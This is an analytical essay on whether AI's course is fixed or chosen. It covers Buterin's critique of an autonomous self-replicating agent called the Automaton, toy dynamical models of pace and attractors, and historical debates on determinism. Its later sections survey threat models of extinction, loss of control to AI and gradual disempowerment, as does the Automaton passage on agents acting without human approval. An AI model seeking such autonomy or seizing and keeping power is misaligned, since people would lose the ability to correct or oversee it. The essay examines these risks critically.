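# Is the course of AI fixed or chosen? Exponential growth, attractor states and the choice of direction

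## The claim, and what attractor, pace and direction mean

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a course that human choices barely alter. Determinists think that an invention comes once the knowledge and tools for it exist, whoever makes it, and that societies then adapt to it. Their opponents think that laws, money, habits and accident determine which of several possible technologies people end up with. The dispute is much older than computing, but much of it now concerns artificial intelligence (AI), where a few companies train the most capable models (frontier AI) and the start-up Mechanize has openly defended a determinist view. If nobody can alter the course of AI, effort spent on slowing or steering it is wasted. Otherwise, it matters which parts of the course people can change and how much effort that takes.

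A view between the two camps is that the arrival of very powerful AI is settled but its form is not. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain who also writes about technology and its risks, stated this view in a single sentence in February 2026. The sentence combines several claims that could be true or false separately, and one of them is in some tension with other remarks he has made.

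### The exchange of February 2026

A product announcement prompted the claim. According to CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*, a developer called Sigil Wen announced on the social network X on 17 February what he described as the first AI able to pay its own way, improve itself and copy itself with no person involved. He called it the Automaton. It is an agent, a program that uses an AI model to take actions as well as answer questions. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports that the agent pays its costs through x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and uses Wen's Conway Terminal system to act online without asking a person first. Wen argued that AI systems are already intelligent enough but lack permission, because the internet is designed for human users.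 He expected agents to outnumber people online by orders of magnitude before long.

Buterin answered on 19 February with "Bro, this is wrong." His main complaint, in the opening lines reproduced in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026), was that such a system lengthens the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* explains this as the length of the loop between what people value and what the AI decides. The loop is short for an assistant that drafts a letter and waits for approval, but an agent that runs for months on its own earnings can go a long way in the wrong direction before anyone corrects it. Buterin thought the result today is only "slop", meaning low-quality output that solves nobody's problem, but that once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous,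 the same design maximises the risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for humans. He also objected that the Automaton was not sovereign, since it ran on infrastructure from OpenAI and Anthropic.

If the Automaton used the same commercial models as ordinary office assistants, then Buterin and Wen disagreed about what to do with a given level of capability, not about how capable AI should be.

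Buterin ended the post with the general claim. "The exponential will happen regardless of what any of us do", he wrote, so the main task of the era is not to make it happen even faster "but rather to choose its direction, and avoid collapse into undesirable attractors."

### Arrival, pace and direction

A reader might take three claims from this. The first is that advanced AI will come whatever anyone does. The second is that nobody can change its pace, meaning how fast AI capabilities grow. The third is that people can change its direction, meaning which kinds of AI, uses and safeguards they develop, and in what order.

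Buterin's wording commits him to the claims about arrival and direction, but the claim about pace is shakier. A warning against making the exponential happen "even faster" makes sense only if somebody could speed it up. Perhaps the pace can move only upward, since any one company can add speed by spending more, while a slowdown needs the others to hold back too. The words "any of us" leave room for this, because people can be powerless individually without being powerless together. One voter will almost certainly not change the result of a large election, yet the voters together decide it.

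The word "exponential" does not settle the matter either. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period, and its rate is usually given as a doubling time. A quantity that starts at C and doubles every D months is C × 2^(t/D) after t months. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, take 40 months if D is 4 and 80 months if D is 8. Both curves are exponential, so "the exponential will happen" could be true and still leave the date of a thousandfold increase open by more than three years.

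Buterin spoke about pace a month later, in a podcast debate with Guillaume Verdon, the founder of Extropic, better known online as Beff Jezos. Verdon speaks for effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which holds that society should push technology forward as fast as it can. The debate came out on 25 March as a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), and again on 9 April as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Its central question was whether anyone can steer acceleration. According to Coinlive, which relays a report from the news outlet PANews, Buterin said he did not oppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, but that reaching it in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four. He thought a four-year delay was worth having, but that a delay of four hundred years was unacceptable. A companion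 Coinlive item says one of his reasons was the fear that AI could make authoritarian control permanent. Both items are short second-hand summaries, so they give the gist of his views but may not preserve his exact wording.

Buterin's preference for eight years is consistent with "regardless of what any of us do" if that phrase refers only to the arrival of AGI, since both roads end there. It would be consistent even with a completely fixed pace, because a person can prefer something that nobody can choose, and Buterin did question whether humanity is able to choose the eight-year road. But he has not treated the pace as beyond influence. In January 2025 he had written, as quoted by Bitcoinist, that accelerating the good is not enough and "we also have to slow down the bad", through regulation that powerful people may dislike. On 8 November 2026, a few days after local votes on data centres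 in ten American states, he argued for slower growth of the computing capacity behind AI, as Frances (2026) reports in *Crypto Bubble Check*. These remarks make the most sense together if he means that arrival is certain, that collective action could shift the date by some years, and that direction matters most. This claim is weaker than the February sentence alone suggests, and more plausible.

Direction may be no easier to change than pace, which is hard to change because many independent developers each gain by going faster. The Automaton is an awkward example of choosing direction, since Buterin disapproved of it only after Wen had built it. Keeping a person in the loop takes time and money, and a company that does so can lose customers to one that doesn't, so competition affects that part of direction in the same way as it affects pace.

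Some choices of direction do not depend on other people's cooperation. Someone who repairs a flaw in widely used software protects its users whether or not any rival cooperates, and Buterin's own programme of defensive acceleration (d/acc) relies heavily on such protections. But a developer who slows down alone achieves little if the rest carry on. So the claim that people can choose direction is likely to hold for some choices and fail for others. The useful test is whether a choice still does any good when other people refuse to join in.

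### Attractors and basins

"Attractor" comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which studies quantities whose rate of change depends on their current values. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, toward which a system moves from many starting points. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. A marble in a bowl has one attractor, the bottom, and the whole bowl is its basin. People who talk of avoiding undesirable attractors assume that there are several, like hollows in a surface, and that it matters which one the system reaches.

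The simplest equation with two hollows is

dx/dt = x − x³ + h

Here x is the state of the system, dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, and h is a steady push from outside. As an illustration, let x be a position on a scale where −1 is an outcome people want to avoid and +1 is one they would welcome.

When h = 0, the rate of change is zero at exactly three points, −1, 0 and +1. At x = 0.5 the rate is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, which is positive, so x rises. At x = 1.2 it is 1.2 − 1.728 = −0.528, so x falls. Every system that starts above 0 therefore ends at +1, and by the same arithmetic every system that starts below 0 ends at −1. These two ranges of starting points are the basins. A system placed exactly at 0 would stay there, like a pencil balanced on its tip, but the slightest disturbance would send it to one side. Two systems that start at 0.01 and −0.01 are almost indistinguishable at first,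 but the first ends at +1 and the second at −1.

A small push toward the good end, h = 0.1, moves the dividing point from 0 to about −0.10. A system that starts at −0.05 would end at −1 without the push, but ends at about +1.05 with it. A system that starts at −0.5 still slides into the bad end state, which the push shifts only from −1 to about −0.95. Whether a modest effort changes the outcome or only makes a bad outcome slightly milder therefore depends on how close the system is to the dividing point when the effort begins.

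A large push does something different in kind. On the negative side, x − x³ reaches its lowest value at x = −1/√3, or about −0.577, where it equals −2/(3√3), or about −0.385. If h is greater than 0.385, the rate of change is positive everywhere on that side, and nothing is left to hold the system there. The bad end state no longer exists, and from any starting point the system ends at the good one. (A push below −0.385 removes the good end state in the same way.)

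The change at this threshold is abrupt. With h = 0.38, a system that starts at −1 rises to about −0.63 and stops. With h = 0.39, it moves slowly through that region and then continues to +1.16. An observer who had tried every push up to 0.38 would have seen the system shift a little and stop each time, and might reasonably have concluded, wrongly, that no push could move it out of the bad state. The historical record on technology can mislead in the same way, because a série of failed efforts to change a trend is what one would see either if change were impossible or if nobody had yet pushed hard enough.

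Whether a temporary push has a permanent effect also depends on how long it lasts. With h = 0.5, a system that starts at −1 needs about 5 units of time to reach 0. If the push stops after 4 units, the system has reached only about −0.3 and slides back to −1. If the push lasts slightly more than 5 units, the system enters the other basin and continues to +1 without further pushing.

The same equation can represent a thoroughgoing determinist's view, because with h fixed at 0.5 it has a single end state whatever the starting point. Buterin's combined view needs at least two quantities: whether advanced AI exists, which has a single attractor, and the condition of the world once it does, which has several. The mathematics allows this but doesn't show that the world is like that. Nobody has an equation for a society or a measurement of how near one is to a dividing point. Real societies also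 have far more than one dimension, and shocks can knock them from one basin to another. People, unlike marbles, can see a hollow ahead and change course. The toy equation is useful because it shows that "small efforts are useless" and "small efforts decide everything" can both be true of the same system, at different places in it.

### When pace changes the destination

Multiplying the whole right-hand side of the equation by 2 makes everything happen twice as fast. With h = 0, a system that starts at 0.1 then takes about 1.5 units of time to reach 0.9 instead of about 3.0. It passes through the same states in the same order and ends in the same place. In any system, multiplying every rate by the same constant changes only the time of arrival. If AI research, safety research, legislation and public understanding all ran at half speed, the world would reach the same destination later. People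 who call slowing down futile therefore have an argument that doesn't depend on politics, because a uniform slowdown would be futile even if everybody agreed to it.

Now suppose instead that only the system's own motion speeds up and the outside push does not:

dx/dt = c(x − x³) + h

The constant c is the speed of the system's own motion. The push needed to remove the bad end state is now 0.385 × c. At c = 1, a push of 0.3 is too weak. At c = 2, the threshold rises to 0.77 and the same push is far too weak. At c = ½, the threshold falls to about 0.19 and the push is more than enough. Here the pace does alter the destination, because slowing the system's own motion does not weaken the push against it.

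The usual example is a race between AI capabilities and the safeguards against their misuse or failure. Suppose that a set of safeguards takes 24 months to build. If capability doubles every 4 months, it doubles six times in that period and ends 64 times greater. If it doubles every 8 months, it doubles three times and ends 8 times greater. If capability is measured by the length of task a model can complete, a model that starts at one hour would reach 64 hours in the first case and 8 hours in the second. These numbers are illustrative. In general, capability grows by a factor of 2^(T/D), where T is the time the safeguards take and D is the doubling time, so the growth depends only on the ratio of T to D.

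If slowing AI also slows work on safeguards, the slowdown loses some or all of its benefit. This could easily happen, since safety researchers use AI models in their own work.

| Capability doubles every | Safeguards take | Growth in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 24 months | 64-fold |
| 8 months | 24 months | 8-fold |
| 8 months | 36 months | about 23-fold |
| 8 months | 48 months | 64-fold |

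In the last row, the safeguards have slowed exactly as much as the capabilities, so the outcome is the same but arrives later. Slowing capabilities changes the outcome only if something else that affects it slows less, or not at all.

Even then, the slower pace may not change the outcome. Both speeds are safe if the safeguards would cope with systems 100 times more capable than today's, and neither is safe if they would fail at 5 times. The slower pace matters only if the point of failure is between 8 and 64 times today's capability, and nobody knows where it is. A wider gap between the two growth figures makes it more likely that the point of failure falls inside it, but that is about the only argument for slowing that can be drawn from the arithmetic.

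A temporary halt works by the same rule. If developers stopped advancing capabilities for 6 of the 24 months and then resumed doubling every 4 months, capability would grow about 23-fold before the safeguards were ready. This assumes that work on the safeguards continues during the halt. Some of that work may need the newest models, because researchers can't easily test a defence against behaviour that no existing model shows. A halt would then help less before such models exist than after.

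Buterin's case in November for slower data centre growth has this structure throughout. As Frances reports it, he expects better algorithms to let today's data centres do in four years, "probably sooner", what bigger ones could do in two, so slower growth would only delay gains in capability. The delay would give people time to "harden the world" against cyberattacks and biological threats. He thinks it would do little harm, because many things besides AI hold science back, so slowing AI by a year would slow other research by much less than a year.

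Buterin's arguments about safety and science both rest on activities that don't depend much on AI and so keep most of their speed when AI slows. That seems fair for stockpiling protective equipment or running a clinical trial. It is less clear for computer security, where defenders may want the strongest available models to find flaws before attackers do. To the extent that defenders rely on those models, slowing AI would also slow their work, and his four years would help less than they seem to.

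Pace can also affect the outcome by changing the gap between rivals. Suppose that one developer is 6 months behind another and follows the same path. While capability doubles every 4 months, the leader is always about 2.8 times as capable as the follower. If growth becomes faster than exponential, so that the doubling time itself shrinks, the same 6-month delay produces a growing gap. Once capability has been doubling every month for half a year, the leader is 64 times as capable. Buterin said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, that exponential growth preserves the ratios of power between competitors, while faster-than-exponential growth widens a lead. This conclusion depends on the follower staying 6 months behind. If laggards can copy the leader's methods sooner, so that the delay shrinks in step with the doubling time, the ratio stays at about 2.8 and the faster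 pace gives neither developer a further advantage.

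## The argument that technology follows a fixed course

Calculating the effects of faster or slower growth is useful in practice only if somebody can change the rate, and a determinist doubts that anybody can for long. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of the automation start-up Mechanize, makes the fullest recent case for that doubt. It compares humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

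### From dependence to inevitability

The argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or light a street with electricity before learning to generate it. Inventions also tend to follow soon after their prerequisites. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in Britain that April. For AI, Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing capacity to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years later, in 2022.

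The essay finds the same regularity in societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than ten thousand years, yet both had irrigated fields, street grids, tax officials and standing armies. The essay concludes that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which any society will find if it keeps looking.

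The remaining premises concern restraint. Governments have held back nuclear power and human cloning, but Barnett and colleagues think neither is a fair test, because other fuels can replace nuclear power and cloning would take at least decades to bring benefits. They think bans fail when a technology offers quick, overwhelming advantages that nothing else can supply. Their main example is nuclear weapons. They also cite Britain's early nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated, and American controls on encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. AI would fit because a machine could in principle perform any task, so a country that abstained would fall far behind. They also expect machines that replace workers to outcompete tools that assist them, because a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be present in each room, while a factory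 can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Anyone who believes that full automation is coming anyway has one less reason to refuse such a job, so the company gains if readers accept the argument. That is a reason to check the premises carefully, though it doesn't make them false. The essay's concessions matter more. It allows that people may be able to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use, and its closing offer to help "accelerate the inevitable" assumes that the date can change. The essay is therefore closer to Buterin on pace than the picture of the stream suggests. It differs from him on direction, since it predicts "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses.

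Dependence between inventions is not enough to support that claim about order. In *Technocalvinism*, a section-by-section reply to the essay, Luke Drago accepts that most inventions need earlier ones, but points out that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. Drago, too, has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI aligned to individual users, and he thanks Buterin for reviewing drafts.

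Dependencies between inventions still leave much of their order open. Suppose that a technology of attack takes five steps, each requiring the one before, that a technology of defence takes five such steps of its own, and that neither chain depends on the other. The ten steps can then happen in 10!/(5! × 5!), or 252, different orders. These range from all the defensive steps coming first to all the offensive steps coming first, and in 42 of them defence never falls behind. Without the dependencies, there would be 3,628,800 possible orders, so the dependencies rule out nearly all of them but still leave open whether defence or attack advances first, which is what Buterin wants to choose. Real chains often share steps, and in such cases the order of invention matters less than who gets to use the shared technology first. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is useful to both attackers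 and defenders.

To get from 252 possible histories to one, a determinist needs something that selects among them.

### What might hold technology to one path

*Do Machines Make History?* (1967), by the economist Robert Heilbroner, argues that technologies develop in a largely fixed sequence. Heilbroner thought the steam-mill followed the hand-mill because it was the next stage in a technical conquest of nature that advances along a single broad path. His evidence was that inventors often come up with the same thing at the same time, that technology makes no great leaps (nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700), and that scientists can predict in general terms what technology will be capable of in 25 or even 50 years.

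Heilbroner explained the sequence by limits on knowledge and manufacturing skill. Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, but it was a toy. An economical engine needed large, accurate iron cylinders, and even in the eighteenth century James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit a piston to one. Other industries also had to be able to adapt their products to the new machine, which took capital that societies accumulate slowly. Heilbroner presented this only as a plausible hypothesis, because a sequence can easily look necessary in hindsight.

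Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), concerns only where technology ends up. It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A war or collapse that ended research for good would not disprove the conjecture, because it applies only if development continues. It would be false if some such capability were physically possible but too hard to reach however long people tried, or if people could develop the only technology that provides it but never did.

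The conjecture supports the view that advanced AI will arrive, provided that it is physically possible and research continues. It does not specify a date, and Bostrom adds that having a capability does not determine whether or how people will use it. He also allows that the order in which technologies arrive may affect the result. The conjecture seems hard to refute, since a believer can always say that a missing capability will arrive later.

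Heilbroner's sequence and Bostrom's destination do little to explain what would force a reluctant society to follow the same course. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism in 2015, which he called military–economic adaptationism. Societies differ in the technologies and institutions they adopt. Some of those differences make a society richer or better armed, and such societies conquer or outcompete others, or are imitated by them. Over time, most surviving societies end up with the useful technology, even if each decision along the way was free. Dafoe also argued that the scale of a study affects what it finds. A historian who studies one invention closely will find many choices, while someone comparing many societies over centuries will find constraint, and both can be right.

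Christopher Bertram's *International Competition in Historical Materialism* had earlier made a similar, probabilistic argument that more advanced technology raises a state's or culture's chance of survival. How quickly such selection works depends on the size of the advantage. If a technology raises an economy's annual growth from 2% to 3%, that economy takes about 71 years to become twice as large as one that started at the same size and did not adopt it. If growth rises from 2% to 10%, this takes just over nine years. The argument from competition is therefore strong for technologies that transform an economy within a decade, but weak for most others.

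That explains why Barnett and colleagues restrict their claim about bans to technologies with quick, overwhelming advantages, but Drago noticed a problem with this restriction. The essay begins by arguing that technologies in general appear almost spontaneously once conditions allow, but later claims only that the decisive ones are irresistible. A determinist can then say that any technology people hold back can't have been decisive. Somebody could fix this by rating the advantages of a set of technologies before checking which ones people restrained, but Barnett and colleagues did not do that.

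The pressure of competition also varies. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of technology to avoid attack or coercion by other countries. If they are right, the pressure that Dafoe describes depends partly on relations between governments, and an agreement that made rivals less afraid of each other would weaken it.

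Effective accelerationists base their argument on physics. In the movement's 2022 founding notes, Verdon and a co-author drew on the physicist Jeremy England, who studies how matter with a steady supply of energy can arrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of it. They treated life, markets and AI as successive products of this tendency. In their view, thermodynamics favours a larger and more intelligent civilisation that captures more energy, and people who try to slow technology are working against the universe.

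The result behind England's work compares a process with its own reverse. If a sequence of molecular motions releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, it is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as the same sequence run backwards, where k is Boltzmann's constant. That is why ash does not turn back into wood. To support determinism about AI, the result would have to rank possible futures, but two different kinds of AI would both release heat, and the formula does not predict which one people will build.

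Thermodynamics doesn't determine when a reaction happens either. Hydrogen and oxygen release energy when they combine into water, yet a mixture can sit in a flask for years. A spark makes it explode, while a fuel cell combines the same gases into water and produces electricity. Water is equally favoured in both cases, but when the reaction happens and how useful it is depend on the apparatus.

It is also unclear whether civilisation matters much to the dissipation of energy. People use roughly 20 trillion watts, while the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight, and a lifeless planet of dark rock would absorb and re-radiate sunlight too. An accelerationist could plausibly reply that groups which capture more energy tend to outcompete those which capture less, but this is Dafoe's mechanism again, and thermodynamics adds little to it.

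### What duplicate inventions can show

Heilbroner and the Mechanize founders both rely on simultaneous invention, which scholars have long documented. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in their 1922 paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which the website Heleo describes. The sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961, according to Brian Potter's essay *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*. Merton concluded that independent multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

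Matt Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists show only that duplication is possible, because their compilers looked for duplicates and did not try to survey the discoveries that had none.

Chance could also produce many duplicates without any discovery being inevitable. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed this point in the late 1970s. Imagine that many people try for each possible discovery, independently of one another, and that each has only a small chance of success. If the average number of successes per discovery is μ, the probability that exactly k people make a given discovery follows the Poisson distribution:

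P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

In one simple case, 1,000 discoveries are possible in some period and μ is 1. In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price had already compared this case with Merton's list.

| Number of independent discoverers | Expected out of 1,000 when μ = 1 | Cases in Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | not counted |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
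| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 14 |

Of the 632 discoveries made in this example, 264 (42%) have more than one discoverer. A historian who looked only at the discoveries that were made would be impressed by how often different people made the same one. Yet 368 of the possible discoveries, more than a third, go unmade in the period.

The chance that nobody makes a discovery is e^(−μ), so for discovery to be nearly certain, say 99% likely, μ would have to be about 4.6. Only about one in twenty of the discoveries made would then have a single discoverer, and triples would outnumber pairs by about three to two. In Merton's list, pairs outnumber triples by three and a half to one. Simonton's own estimates of μ were a little below 1.

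The bottom row of the table gives determinism more support. The model predicts 4 discoveries with five or more discoverers, and Merton found 14. One natural explanation is that μ is low for most discoveries and high for a few that many people were pursuing at once. It is presumably high for advanced AI, which thousands of well-funded researchers are trying to build. Merton also could not count people who would have made a discovery a year later, because people usually stop looking for something once they hear that somebody has found it.

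That second problem also affects attempts to measure the rate. Potter reports Clancy's tentative estimates that 2–3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous and that an invention has perhaps an 8% chance of being reinvented in the next decade, though the studies of inventions vary greatly. If the chance stayed at 8% per decade, half of all inventions would have taken 83 years or more to come from somebody else had their inventors failed. This surely overstates the wait, since few people bother to reinvent a device they can already buy. But someone who knows of simultaneous invention only from Hall and Héroult would probably have guessed a rate far higher than 8%.

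The model also assumes that discoverers do not influence one another, which can be hard to establish even when everyone involved is still alive to ask. Suppose two groups publish the same proof within weeks of each other, and the first accuses the second of adopting its method after hearing about unpublished work. The second group denies it, and no outsider can check what its members had heard.

If the denial is true, this is a double discovery of the kind Merton collected. But if one group followed the other's approach, as the accusation claims, the close dates are little evidence of what would have happened if the first group had never started. One group can also influence another without any copying, since a rumour that a method looks promising can save a rival months of work. And when two groups use similar AI models, both may get the same idea from them, so coincidences could become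 more common with no increase in independent discovery.

### Late inventions and different forms

Lists of duplicates leave out inventions that people could have made long before they did. Potter has since looked for these systematically, using Anthropic's model Claude to assess when each of a wide range of inventions first became feasible. *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports that most could not have come much earlier. Powered flight, for instance, needed an engine with a high power-to-weight ratio. Such engines appeared around 1880, which made flight feasible from the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete, however, came very long after they first became feasible.

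This is better evidence than a list of coincidences, because Potter did not pick his cases for being simultaneous, and on the whole it favours the determinist. However, every judgement about feasibility is made in hindsight. *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, from The Roots of Progress, gives the cotton gin and the bicycle as inventions that seem to have come late, and warns that people argue past each other about such cases when they are not precise. If the sample contains only inventions that somebody eventually made, it also leaves out any that were feasible but never made. A delay of about fifteen years between feasibility and flight is short by historical standards, but it is far longer than the difference between four and eight years that Buterin cares about.

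The wheel is a more awkward case for Barnett and colleagues, who list it among the things that separate civilisations developed independently. Drago replies that Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, even though the Maya built paved causeways, one more than sixty miles long. Historians often attribute this to a lack of draught animals. Drago answers that wheelbarrows and handcarts need none, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo on the animals' backs.

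His example is strong evidence against the idea that useful technology follows promptly once people have the ingredients. It is weaker evidence against Dafoe, because the Spanish arrived with better weapons as well as wheels, conquered the Aztecs, and brought the cart with them, as a theory of selection between societies would predict. But this process took many centuries, during which people in Mexico lived without carts.

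Even when a technology is certain to arrive, its form can remain open. Heilbroner quoted a tally by the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan of 21 basically different ways of flying, four ways of making uranium explosive and 20 or 30 ways of controlling birth. Heilbroner took this as a sign that inventions do not arrive at random, which seems right. But the tally also undermines the claim that a problem has only one efficient solution. A society that is bound to get birth control may get a method that women control or one that men control, and the difference matters a lot to the people using it.

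The telephone, too, was coming whoever ended up controlling it. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted nearly identical designs to the patent office. Potter, in a passage reproduced by (Roughly) Daily (2025), says that Bell was ahead by a few hours, and that Western Union, which owned the rights to Gray's version, fought Bell's company at a cost of millions of dollars until Bell won in 1879. If Bell had lost, a telegraph company would have owned the rights to the telephone.

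Adoption also depends on policy. Heilbroner writes that interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but did not catch on in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. They succeeded in America, where the government supported them and labour was expensive. He concluded that technology constrains a society without determining its politics, a view he called "soft determinism", a phrase from William James. He thought the computer would certainly bring technicians and bureaucrats, but could not say whether it would bring capitalists or commissars.

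Drago applies a similar argument to the choice between AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them. Individual customers outnumber the companies buying automation and can give faster feedback, so assistive products might improve and become cheaper more quickly, as solar panels did. Part of his case rested on the weakness of AI agents in 2025, and agents have improved a lot since. He also concedes that demand for assistive tools depends on ordinary people having money to spend, so the choice could disappear once automation has put enough of them out of work. The Mechanize founders have a strong reply about the long run, because having a person supervise every task does limit how much a company can produce. But their reply leaves open which kind of AI will come first and how long people will have to prepare for the other.

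### Inevitable eventually, inevitable soon

The Poisson model can make the difference between "eventually" and "soon" exact. Suppose that the chance of somebody achieving a certain technology is constant over time, at a rate of λ per year. The probability that it has arrived after t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

If λ is greater than zero, this probability rises towards 1 as t grows, so the technology is inevitable in Bostrom's sense. If λ is 0.2, the probability after ten years is 86%. If λ is 0.02, it is 18% after ten years and takes a century to reach 86%. Somebody who proves that a technology will come has shown that λ is not zero, but whether people alive today should plan for it depends on the size of λ.

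The same formula clarifies Buterin's phrase "any of us". Suppose that 20 teams are pursuing the technology independently, and that each alone would take 40 years on average. The expected wait for the first success is 40/20, or 2 years. If one team gives up, the wait becomes 40/19 years, a delay of about five weeks. If ten give up, it becomes 4 years. Mechanize would therefore change almost nothing by withdrawing, while an agreement covering half the field would double the expected wait. The example somewhat overstates the effect of collective action, because the remaining teams might hire the staff of those that stopped. It may also understate what one team can do, if a few unusual people or ideas make that team much faster than the rest.

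Drago says that individual decisions have brought artificial general intelligence decades closer. Google published its paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable. Donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return, and the company released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Drago gives no method for his estimate of decades, and a determinist will answer that another laboratory would soon have done the same. Even if he is right, all of these choices sped up AI development. They show that its pace was not fixed, but not that slowing it down is as easy as speeding it up. Buterin seems to assume, in his phrase "even faster", that slowing it down is harder.

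In *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described "technodeterminist" uses the stream metaphor to argue against the Mechanize founders. Water runs downhill, but lakes sit high above the sea and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The essay's better example is the end of the British Empire. It argues that Britain was bound to lose its empire because a small country could not bear the cost of running it for ever. Yet Canada and Australia became independent gradually, while the end of British rule in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Anyone who said in 1900 that independence was inevitable would have been right, but would have told Indians almost nothing about how it would happen, which was what they most needed to know.

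Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, disputes the assumption that humanity will always be as poorly coordinated as it is now. He sees a trend towards greater coordination, and argues that a civilisation able to act on shared intentions could choose among possible technologies. Heilbroner made a similar point in 1967. He thought determinism was a problem of a particular period, in which markets and science had unleashed technical change while the means of public control were still rudimentary.

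Kulveit's objection applies to Dafoe's mechanism in particular. Selection depends on competition between rivals, so if all the major powers kept to an agreement to abstain, none would fall behind, at least until one of them cheated. This doesn't establish that such an agreement is realistic. Kulveit describes a race between people building tools for coordination and people building technology that makes human labour worthless, but he doesn't estimate which is moving faster. If coordination is slower, a delay of a few years, which makes no difference in the long run Bostrom considers, could determine whether anyone is able to choose.

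## The end states people want to avoid, and whether they would last

Buterin's sentence mentions "undesirable attractors" without naming any. Writers on the long-term future have four main candidates: extinction or loss of control to AI, a slow loss of human influence over institutions, permanent rule by a small group, and a future that results from competition without anyone choosing it. A state is an attractor only if many starting points lead to it and it lasts through disturbances. It can easily meet one condition without the other, just as people arrive at a large railway station from every direction but don't stay there.

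| Candidate | What would pull the world in | What would hold it there |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control to AI | Competitors hand power to AI faster than they learn to control it | The dead can't rebuild, and a more capable AI could stop survivors from retaking power |
| Gradual disempowerment | Machines do people's work more cheaply | Institutions no longer need people, who have lost their means of resistance |
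| Permanent rule by a few | A ruler with loyal AI needs fewer willing soldiers and officials | AI enforces the rules, and no rival is left |
| A future set by competition | Groups that adopt an advantageous practice displace the rest | Any group that gives the practice up loses out |

### Extinction and loss of control

Extinction is the most lasting of the four end states. Humans would be gone for good, though civilisation might return without them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than a half, provided that most other mammals survived. If no species did, he thinks there is a roughly even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances are exactly a half, this region would be left without a civilisation in only a quarter of cases.

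The world could end in extinction without anything pushing it there, if every other state carries some risk of extinction. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of extinction within 1,000 years is 63%, and it approaches certainty after that. But if the risk starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, the total chance over all future time is only about 13%. Whether most paths end in extinction therefore depends on whether the risk fades, and nobody knows if it will.

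*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists three ways people could lose control to AI: militaries and companies could come to depend so heavily on automation that people no longer have meaningful control, somebody could deliberately release a powerful system, or automated AI research could outrun its safeguards. A deliberate release would depend on one person's choice, but dependence and hasty research are more like a pull because competition rewards both. The loss of control could plausibly last if an AI system able to seize power could also keep it, though this assumes that the system would try to.

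### Losing influence without a takeover

The most detailed argument is about dependence on automation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system plots to take it and AI capability never jumps suddenly.

Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need human work. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers' pay has made up about 60% of national output for over a century. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their labour. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse an order. Culture has a similar limit, since an ideology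 that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

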